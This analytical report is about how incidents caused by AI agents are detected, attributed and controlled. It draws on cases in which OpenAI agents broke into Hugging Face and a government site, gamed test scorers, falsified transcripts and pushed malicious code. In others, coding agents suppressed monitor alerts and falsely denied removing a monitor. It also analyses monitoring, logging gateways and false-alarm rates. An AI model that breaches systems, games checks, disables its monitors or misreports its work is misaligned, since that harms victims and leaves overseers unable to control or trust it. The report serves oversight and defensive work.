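Reports of how long detection took can be misleading. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* puts the delay at about a week, roughly how long OpenAI took to discover its own part in the incident, but Hugging Face had acted about two days after the first data left its machines.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff didn't yet know that their own agents were responsible, though they had seen several warning signs. In late May an internal team had observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and going online when it wasn't allowed to. After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the outage on 5 July,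 OpenAI rebuilt the server. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online the next day.

OpenAI's monitoring had therefore detected part of the problem two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize how significant the agents' messages to one another were. An outside recorder might have raised the same alerts, but it would have helped only if someone outside the testing team had received them and been able to stop the test.

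### Matching two companies' evidence

While investigating the 19 July alert about OpenAI's own systems, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same third-party account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

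Neither company alone could have made this attribution as firmly. A server name in an intruder's traffic is only a lead, because intruders often work through other people's machines. But two companies are very unlikely to find the same secret credentials in unrelated incidents.

The match might have come sooner if the companies had set up a routine way to compare stolen credentials. They could exchange hashes instead of the credentials themselves, because long random keys, unlike short customer numbers, are practically impossible to guess from their hashes.

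### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline in late July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

Most of this detail came from the agents' logs rather than either company's official logs. The agents had taken over a machine rented by a cloud provider's customer and used it as a base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with records from its own platform. With only the platform's records, the reconstruction would probably have had many more gaps, and a company can't count on an intruder leaving its logs behind.

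Hugging Face used AI agents to read the records, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs in-house. An outside firm that plans to investigate incidents with a commercial model should check beforehand that the provider will allow it.

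Hugging Face described the intruder as "the agent", in the singular, and inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records reached different conclusions on both points. More platform logs might not have fixed these weaknesses in Hugging Face's account.

### What METR and Redwood Research could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the material that they worked from:

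- about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the models' raw reasoning
- more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

Seeing the raw reasoning counts as model access, since customers don't receive it. The investigators couldn't query the research model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data.

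They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Hugging Face's guess that the agents wanted the answers was reasonable, since they did take files connected with the test, but those files were useful for either purpose.

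The investigators also tested whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts lacked some activity, so the set covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The test required two records of the same events, as did the same test that revealed the missing email at Zhao's law firm.

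The check wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied both records. OpenAI had also copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. The investigators found no sign that agents had altered the board and thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule it out. A fingerprint of the board taken on 13 July and given to an outsider would have shown whether anyone changed the existing messages after that date.

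METR and OpenAI also disagree about the reliability of the transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record of some tool calls. All of these were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two organisations may mean different logs, but as written their statements are hard to reconcile. A record of the same commands, kept outside the agents' machines, could help settle the matter.

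The terms of the investigation limited it too. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge in their report that they wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The report is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but METR saw these records because OpenAI allowed it, and another developer might refuse access.

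### An email to Services Australia

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. One of OpenAI's agents got into its Medicare statistics website during a research task about medical spending. Documents released in parliament give the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

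| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in UTC) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily check |
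| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists |
| 23 September | The prime minister announces the incident |

OpenAI's own record of the agent's run revealed the incident. It showed what the agent had done and whose agent it was, so the company could detect the incident and attribute it at the same time. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the run, in a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and another 29 days to tell the agency.

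The timeline shows no sign that Services Australia noticed anything before the email, although the agent had created a small test file on its server. The site answers questions from the public, so the agent's requests may have looked like ordinary traffic. The agent was also active for only about an hour, compared with days for the agents at Hugging Face.

OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agency could check this against its own server logs if it had kept them since June. A victim that deletes its logs after 30 or 60 days to save money would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account by the time the email arrived. Investigations were still under way when the prime minister spoke on 23 September.

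### Contained in an hour, after three days

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents began unauthorised activity on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

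The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, giving them open internet access and turning off the developers' cyber-misuse filters. It ran the challenge 122 times and later found 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

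The traffic alert showed only that data was leaving in an unusual way, so the staff had to read the agent's transcript to find the malicious code. Because the institute ran both the agent and the network, it could tell immediately which run the traffic came from. To find the other runs, it searched all the transcripts automatically and had experts read them.

People outside the institute had noticed part of the incident. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. GitHub, which hosts the project, had records of the agents' activity there and worked with the institute to remove what the agents had left behind.

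The institute found no real-world harm from the incident. It cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real internet, or to what extent it believed this was part of the exercise. The institute also concedes that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. A general network alarm caught the agent only when one of its actions produced unusual traffic, and most of what an agent does on a popular website looks like other users' traffic.

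### Traces on public websites

Outsiders have also found agents' activity without help from the developer, but they have more trouble proving whose agents were involved. On a German wiki that anyone can edit, agents made more than 15,000 edits, many of them to share ways of cheating on tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators were deleting the pages in June, months before researchers publicly connected them with OpenAI. The moderators had noticed the activity and could limit it, but that didn't show where it came from.

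About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. The researchers also found that the edits stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The timing is stronger evidence because it would be harder for an unrelated prankster to arrange.

Network addresses can help trace activity to its source, though often less than people expect. Reuters spoke to several investigators who had found similar activity elsewhere. Some had traced it to addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The investigators' counts of affected websites differed, though all were above ten.

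Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, reported activity on a larger scale, with OpenAI's agents collecting data from 55 government and institutional websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic, the International Energy Agency and two US agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relies on the Financial Times, adds that some records of the activity had been deleted or were no longer accessible to outsiders.

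The firm couldn't determine whether the agents meant to conceal their activity or were only working around the limits of a test. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks", and the SEC said that nobody had accessed private information. Both could be right, because agents can collect public data from 55 websites without breaking into any of them. To separate the harmless visits from any harmful ones, an investigator would need the websites' server logs and OpenAI's record of what it had asked the agents to do.

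### When the damage is obvious

The case of PocketOS, a software company where a coding agent deleted a database, is different. When a company's software can no longer find its data, the company knows something is wrong without a detector, but it still needs to find out who sent the deletion and whether anything else is missing.

The hosting company's record is usually the most useful one for a deletion like this, since it can show the command, the time and the credential used. If the credential was a developer's, the investigator also needs the harness's record. If the database's owner kept its agent logs in the same database, the deletion would have destroyed them too.

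### How long each step took

| Case | First noticed by, and from what | First harmful act to noticing | First harmful act to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim, from its security data | About 2 days | 9 days |
| Services Australia | OpenAI, from its records of old runs | Up to 54 days | Up to 54 days, but 84 before the victim read about it |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, from outbound traffic | Up to 3 days | The same day as noticing |
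| German wiki | Moderators, from the pages themselves | Unclear | Months after the moderators noticed |

Somebody eventually found these cases and made them public, so they can't show how many incidents nobody has noticed. They also all involve agents that touched someone else's systems. If an agent caused harm entirely inside its developer's network, outsiders would have nothing to find.

### Rules, baselines and AI readers

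The simplest way for software to look for incidents in a log is to apply fixed rules, such as raising an alert if an agent reads a password file or a test machine scans the network. Rules take few resources, and a reviewer can see exactly why one fired, but they catch only what somebody thought of beforehand.

An agent that breaks into a company tends to go through the same stages as a human intruder. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules that its customers could already turn on. The exercise is useful, but Elastic did it after Hugging Face had published the details, and it doesn't show that alerts from those rules would have stood out from the others on the day.

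A learned baseline is a statistical description of normal activity. The detector measures something, such as the data that a machine sends each night, and computes how far a new value is from the average:

```
score = (new value - average) / standard deviation
```

If a machine sends an average of 40 megabytes a night, with a standard deviation of 5, a night with 80 megabytes is 8 standard deviations above the average and would trigger almost any alarm. Unlike a rule, the detector can flag an attack that nobody anticipated.

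But a baseline includes any bad behavior that was already happening when it was measured. If a company starts measuring a week after its agent scheduled the nightly upload of customer records to a public folder, the upload becomes part of the average, and the detector would raise an alarm only when the upload stopped. Baselines are also difficult to use on agents whose normal work looks like an attack. In June, OpenAI's responders traced the network scanning to a test of hacking ability, where some scanning is to be expected.

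An AI reader is a language model that reads the log and judges whether the agent did something wrong. It can use context that a rule can't, such as the fact that a user asked for a summary but the agent sent an email. Hugging Face used one to sort signals before anyone knew of the intrusion, and others to reconstruct it afterwards. METR's investigators could not have read their transcripts in six days without AI readers, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long.

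METR's readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They often described events from the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which made a malicious code change sound more innocent than it was. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and say they couldn't rule out that it misled them on purpose. Using a model from a different developer would reduce that risk.

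### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one. Measuring how often it makes either error requires logs for which the right answers are already known, and real incidents rarely come with them. METR's classifier found 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, but the investigators came across several more that it had missed, including the transcript of the agent that started the message board. They don't know how many others it missed, so nobody can calculate the share it caught.

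The result also depends heavily on how the behavior is defined. METR's readers looked for agents that had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts, and found at least 20% under a strict definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some tampering with the scorer. Anyone comparing two detectors should first check that both use the same definition.

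Controlled tests provide firmer numbers, though for a narrower task. When Dai and colleagues tested AI readers on altered records, even the reader with the fewest false alarms wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. That rate would overwhelm anyone monitoring a busy company with false alarms, because harmful actions are so rare.

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others:

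```
true alerts   = 90% of 10        = 9
false alerts  = 0.1% of 999,990  = about 1,000
total alerts                     = about 1,009
share that are true = 9 / 1,009  = about 0.9%
```

More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless actions. These numbers are invented, but any detector of rare events has the same problem. Only the false-alarm rate changes in the next table.

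| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | About 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine would barely change these shares, so a company with too many alerts should reduce false alarms first.

How much work false alarms create depends on what the company has promised to do about them. Under OpenAI's new procedure, its monitors page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If the company in the example spent 30 minutes on each of its 1,009 daily alerts, it would need about 500 hours of work a day, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. It would have to limit this procedure to a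 small fraction of its alerts, and might leave out the one that mattered.

A second check can reduce the number of false alerts. Suppose an AI reader examines the 1,009 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About eight true alerts and ten false ones would remain, which one person could review in a day. But this assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flagged the same unusual but harmless job, far more of the false alerts would remain.

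Grouping actions also reduces the number of items to review. Hugging Face's 17,600 actions formed 6,280 clusters, about a third as many. A long incident gives the detector many chances. If it catches only 10% of harmful actions, and the chances are independent, the probability that it misses 50 in a row is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a detector that can't recognize one kind of action will miss it every time the agent repeats it. Still, having more chances should make outside records more likely to reveal a four-day campaign than a single visit to a statistics website.

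Even a modest detector is useful where incidents are common. At the UK AI Security Institute, 10 of the 122 runs contained unauthorised actions. A detector with the same error rates as the example, applied to whole runs, would have flagged nine of them and probably none of the other 112. So a firm's job is far easier if it can find out which agents are undergoing risky tests and watch those closely, rather than watch everything.

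### Are records of actions enough?

People who build monitoring systems disagree about whether those systems need the model's reasoning as well as its actions. A NIST workshop in May 2026 called for recording signals from the model's reasoning, because the usual tools for monitoring networks and individual machines miss some failures. If that is right, an outside firm without access to the model will miss those failures too.

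Some failures leave the network and the machine looking normal. An agent with permission to read customer files might read one for the wrong reason, or it might give a customer advice that it has reason to know is wrong. In both cases, every program runs as intended, and a log of the tool calls may contain nothing unusual.

OpenAI's experience provides some support for the workshop's view. The company claims that its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it comes from applying today's monitors to an incident that OpenAI has studied closely, and it doesn't account for how many false alarms the monitors would have raised among all the other tests that week.

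The strongest evidence on the other side is that action records revealed most of these incidents. Hugging Face had no agent reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute's alert came from network traffic, as did OpenAI's on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in and long before reasoning monitors would have paged anyone. OpenAI's responders did not understand what that alert meant. Reasoning might have helped them, since an agent's description of its plan is easier to interpret than a burst of network scanning.

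Action records are usually better evidence of what happened to a victim, such as which files left its systems, because reasoning only shows what a model wrote before it acted. The reasoning was still clearly useful for finding out why the incident happened. It corrected Hugging Face's account of the agents' aim, which network data could not have done. However, METR's investigators suspect that the agents wrote so freely partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If a developer did train on it, its agents' reasoning might look harmless even when their actions did not.

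An outside firm can't collect an AI agent's reasoning on its own, but it can ask for it in a contract and ask the developer to keep the raw text long enough for investigators to read it after an incident.

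## Whether outside logs can support AI control

Hugging Face noticed its intruder fairly quickly, but only after data had left its machines. AI control means limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do. People who work on it assume that training may have failed and that the model may be working against them. Similarly, a bank that requires two people to approve every large transfer doesn't have to work out which employees are honest.

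An outside log can support AI control only if five premises hold:

1. The agent's consequential actions pass the recorder.
2. The record distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones.
3. Someone judges the record before the harm is irreversible.
4. Neither the agent nor the operator can switch the recorder off unnoticed.
5. The recorder runs where the risk lies.

All five conditions have to hold for the same action. If each held for 90% of an agent's harmful actions, independently of the others, the log would help with only about 59% of those actions.

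### Which actions have to pass the recorder

Outside logs miss any action that avoids every recorder, and an untrustworthy agent has more reason than an honest one to avoid them. But control doesn't require a record of everything. An agent can read files and rewrite drafts without hurting anyone. To do serious damage, it usually has to send something out, spend money or change something that other people rely on. In most companies, those actions go through a few systems, such as the payment service, the mail server, the main database and the outbound network gateway. An operator can put a recorder at each one and block the other routes.

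Even a company that owns all the machines may find it hard to cover all its agents. METR and Redwood Research estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic, counting models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring, and the rest was outside the system, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate describes the system up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system. An outside vendor would probably start with lower coverage, since each of a customer's teams would have to connect its agents to the vendor's gateway.

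### Telling harmful actions from harmless ones

An outside firm sees what an agent does but often not the reasoning behind it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in simulated tests, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

One reply is that developers, too, are becoming less able to see a model's reasoning. Many of them monitor its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

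Customers of some models already receive part of the reasoning, and a gateway can record whatever they receive. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares three providers. Anthropic's interface can return the reasoning in full, summarise it or leave it out. OpenAI returns only summaries. Google displays the reasoning in its web console, but programs that call the model get only a cryptographic signature. An outside firm's disadvantage therefore varies by provider, and it shrinks as the developers' own view of the reasoning gets worse. This is only a partial answer, because it doesn't make action logs any better at revealing harm.

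A control measure can sort actions by their consequences instead of the agent's intentions. A rule that holds every deletion of a customer database for review doesn't have to determine the agent's motive. The rule will hold legitimate deletions too, but if the agent rarely needs to delete a database, a person can review them all. The firm then avoids most of the false alarms that overwhelm a detector of rare events.

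This approach doesn't work when the harm is in the quality of the agent's work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a capable model could sabotage AI research by altering some numbers or burying inconvenient results. Even if a log recorded every edit, a reviewer who didn't know the research would have trouble telling sabotage from an honest mistake. The log would be useful once someone grew suspicious, since it would list everything else the agent had changed.

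### From recording to blocking

A recorder can hold or block an action only if it sits in the action's path and the harness waits for its answer. The operator also needs a rule for which actions to stop, a person to decide the cases the rule doesn't settle, and a plan for when the recorder fails. A system that lets actions through during a failure is "fail-open", and one that stops them is "fail-closed".

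Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a program that makes this step. Aegis attaches to the software libraries that an agent uses to talk to a model. When a reply contains a tool call, Aegis suspends the agent and sends the call to a gateway, which checks it in three stages:

1. **Extraction.** The gateway collects all the text in the call's arguments, including text nested inside other data. If there is too much to collect, it treats the call as suspicious.
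2. **Scanning.** It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as malicious database commands, access to sensitive files and leaks of personal data. The contents of the arguments outweigh the tool's name, so a dangerous call doesn't pass because its tool has a harmless name.
3. **Policy.** It checks the call against the operator's own rules. The operator can write a rule in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into a form that the program can apply.

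The gateway allows low-risk and medium-risk calls, blocks those that break a policy, and holds high-risk ones for a person to review. During a hold, the agent can't use other tools or call the model again. The reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the signs of risk, then allows or blocks the call. Aegis checks for the reviewer's decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes.

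Aegis signs an entry for every decision and adds it to a hash chain, so the record includes calls that never ran. In the customer-service case, it could have preserved both the blocked first email and the approval of the second. But Aegis assumes its gateway is trusted, so an outsider who distrusts the operator would want someone else to run the gateway or at least hold a fingerprint of the log.

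Yuan and colleagues tested three things:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks based on documented techniques | Blocked all 48 |
| 500 harmless tool calls | Wrongly flagged 6 (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 consecutive calls | Median 8.3 milliseconds; 95% took up to 14.7 and 99% up to 23.1 |

The 48 attacks were selected rather than randomly sampled, and they came from the same body of known techniques that patterns like these are meant to catch. The perfect score shows that the patterns work on familiar attacks. It gives little evidence that they would catch an agent that causes harm with an ordinary call, such as a refund to the wrong person, because no pattern in the text would distinguish that refund from a correct one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack.

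The six false alarms were all legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembled a common attack. An agent that made 500 similar calls a day would be wrongly stopped about six times. Operators can exempt a particular tool, but each exemption removes a little protection.

Nian and colleagues report the same median of 8.3 milliseconds in *Auditable Agents*, but Yuan and Zhao worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. The test ran on a local installation. A gateway at an outside firm would add a network round trip of perhaps tens of milliseconds. That is still short compared with a model's reply time, which Yuan and colleagues put at one to 30 seconds.

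### Reviewing before or after the action

Human approval takes much longer than the software check. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls an hour, 2% of them need approval, and each approval takes five minutes. The agent would wait 20 minutes for every hour of work. A reviewer covering 30 such agents would get 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each, and would probably start approving them without reading.

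Review after the fact avoids these delays, and it can still prevent harm if the following holds:

```
time to record + time to judge + time to stop the agent
    < time until the harm is irreversible
```

In the nightly backup example, if the agent schedules the job at four in the afternoon and the upload starts at two in the morning, a reviewer has ten hours to read the script and cancel it. A recorder that can't block anything would be enough, provided it kept the script's text and somebody read it the same day. In the Hugging Face incident, three days passed between the agents reaching the internet and extracting the first data. But a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's database may leave no time to react.

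| Action | Can someone undo it? | Review after the fact | Review before execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Yes | Usually enough | Delays work for little benefit |
| Schedule a job for tonight | Yes, until the job runs | Enough if somebody reads it in time | Safer for jobs that send data out |
| Pay a large refund | Sometimes, if the bank can recall it | Enough only if very quick | Worth the wait |
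| Delete data that has no backup | No | Too late | Necessary |
| Send customer records to a stranger | No | Can only limit further leaks | Necessary |

Operators can make more actions safe to review later by making them reversible. A database that keeps deleted records for a week, or a mail server that waits ten minutes before sending, gives the reviewer time without delaying the agent.

A monitor can also review an agent's work while it is in progress. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes such a service for customers' agents. The service reviews the model's reasoning and actions "asynchronously", meaning the agent doesn't wait for the verdict, and can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

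Stopping the agent can take time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also said isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services. A firm that only keeps the log would have to reach someone who is available and able to cancel the agent's credentials.

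### When agents weaken their own monitors

In October OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its coding agents weakened the system that monitored them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback from Slack into test tasks for AI models, and told it not to post any messages. After the agent had processed 82 items, the monitor requested a check but couldn't save its reasons to a database, and the job stalled, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). The researcher told the agent to change where the results went and run the job again.

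The agent gave the repair to a subagent. At first, both treated safety alerts as exempt from the ban on messages. The main agent then reversed that position and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept running and saved its findings but no longer alerted anyone. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

On 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to move some software to a new setup by copying an existing example. Another agent had warned it never to disable the monitor. The first agent passed the job to a subagent with a weaker version of that warning, and both treated the example as permission to leave the monitor out. The first agent reported that the work was complete and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly, it falsely denied having removed the monitor.

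OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened. Neither received the top severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off for that software, though the agent itself was still monitored.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why the agents did this. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have some tendency to evade it. OpenAI plans to run paired tests, restart agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activations. An outside recorder couldn't examine activations, but it would be useful even without an explanation, because a security team that receives no alert is equally uninformed whether the agent was scheming or too literal.

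In both incidents, the agents could change part of the monitoring during an ordinary engineering job. It would therefore be safer to keep the recorder, its settings and the list of people it alerts in a system for which the agent has no credentials. An outside firm's gateway meets this condition by default, unless the agent works through the account of an employee who administers the gateway. An executive of the security company Mitiga recommends something similar in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and prefers the log of the system that receives the agent's actions, because that system writes it. Mitiga has a commercial interest in better monitoring, but the advice fits OpenAI's incidents well.

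Separation doesn't make a failure noticeable. For that, somebody has to expect a signal and raise an alarm when it doesn't arrive. A recorder can send an outside party a short signed message every minute, often called a heartbeat. OpenAI's three kinds of failure show that heartbeats alone aren't enough:

| What went wrong | Would a missing heartbeat have shown it? | What else could have shown it |
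|---|---|---|
| The monitor ran, but its alerts went to nobody | Probably not, because the monitor was still running | A harmless test event whose alert an outsider expects to receive |
| The migrated software had no monitor | Yes, if the outsider knew that it should have one | A check of the new setup before it starts |
| An agent launched new software without monitoring | No, because nobody expected a heartbeat from it | A list of all running software, compared with the list of monitored software |

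An operator can still switch off an outside recorder, but the firm running it would see the heartbeat signals stop. Whether the firm then tells anyone other than the client depends on its contract and on who pays it.

OpenAI's remedies don't involve an outsider. Its automatic reviewer, which all internal work with Codex must use, now looks for attempts to disable monitoring and blocks them. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a written argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. The second remedy seems more important, because it would stop unmonitored software without having to catch the agent removing the monitor.

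### What three US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026, after the two incidents but before OpenAI disclosed them, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The practices deal with "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's rules or safeguards.

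Several of them correspond closely to the five premises. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and a legal analysis in the National Law Review describe the relevant parts:

- **Monitored gateway.** Operators should limit agents to a strict list of permitted network addresses and route the access they need through a gateway that somebody monitors.
- **Protected monitors and logs.** Agents should have no way to reach or interfere with either. Logs should resist tampering, carry timestamps and contain enough to reconstruct tool calls and reasoning. Operators should also keep rejected tool calls when an investigation needs them.
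- **Shutdown.** Operators should have a policy for shutting agents down after unintended activity, failed controls, or an outage of the monitors or tampering with them. Before a restart, they should confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown all work.
- **Outside evaluators.** Independent auditors and evaluators should assess how the organisation controls and monitors its agents and detects incidents.

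Stopping an agent whenever its monitor fails addresses the fourth premise better than an alarm does, because an agent that disables its monitor also stops its own work. But the policy also stops agents when the monitor fails by accident. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and the agent would be idle for all of them. If one vendor served a thousand companies, a single fault could stop the agents at all of them. Operators might reasonably block only risky actions during an outage and let agents continue reading and drafting.

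The advice on outside evaluators doesn't require an outside log keeper, so an operator could follow it while running its own gateway, storing the logs itself and having an auditor visit once a year.

The Mitiga executive also complains that the practices list the model, the harness, the machine and the network as places to monitor, but omit the keys and tokens an agent uses to access other services. The executive's other complaint is that the practices count an action as instructed if it came from a hidden instruction in something the agent read, which excludes it from the definition of a control incident. That distinction matters much less when deciding whether to block an action, since a stolen customer list does the same damage either way, though it may be sensible for studying why models misbehave.

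After its own incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute adopted some of the same measures. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, so the controls were evidently practical for an organisation with a few test systems, though a large developer has far more agents to cover.

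### Where a recorder can be deployed

Agents run by a model developer's customers are the easiest to cover, because a company can route them through a vendor's gateway and have it hold payments and deletions without the developer's permission. They deserve attention because they handle money and personal data, and far more companies run agents than train models.

But some of the most serious risks arise before a model reaches customers, when a gateway at a retailer would record none of its actions. Developers use their strongest models internally before release, sometimes without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The models that broke into Hugging Face were of this kind, and one of them had never been available to the public. Agents inside a developer also help to build the next generation of models. According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than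 80% of the company's internal code.

By the Mitiga executive's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about 30 accounts between July and October of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, whose own logs might have held some evidence of them. The rest apparently stayed inside the laboratories. The count can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are elsewhere, because it includes only what four companies chose to publish. OpenAI, for instance, decides what to report under its own voluntary framework, set out in September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

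An outsider can record a laboratory's internal agents only with the laboratory's consent, and the White House accord doesn't change that. Consent can come with restrictions, as it did when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what was missing.

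AI companies worry that outside staff could carry their secrets to rivals. A permanent recorder would hold far more of those secrets than two researchers could remember. As a compromise, the laboratory could keep the full log in its own building, in storage that its staff and agents can't alter, and send the outside firm only fingerprints, heartbeats, counts of running agents and the most serious alerts. The firm could then notice a silent monitor or a rewritten log without reading the research. It would need the right to inspect the full entries after an alert, and the laboratory would have to grant that right in advance, without knowing what the entries will contain.
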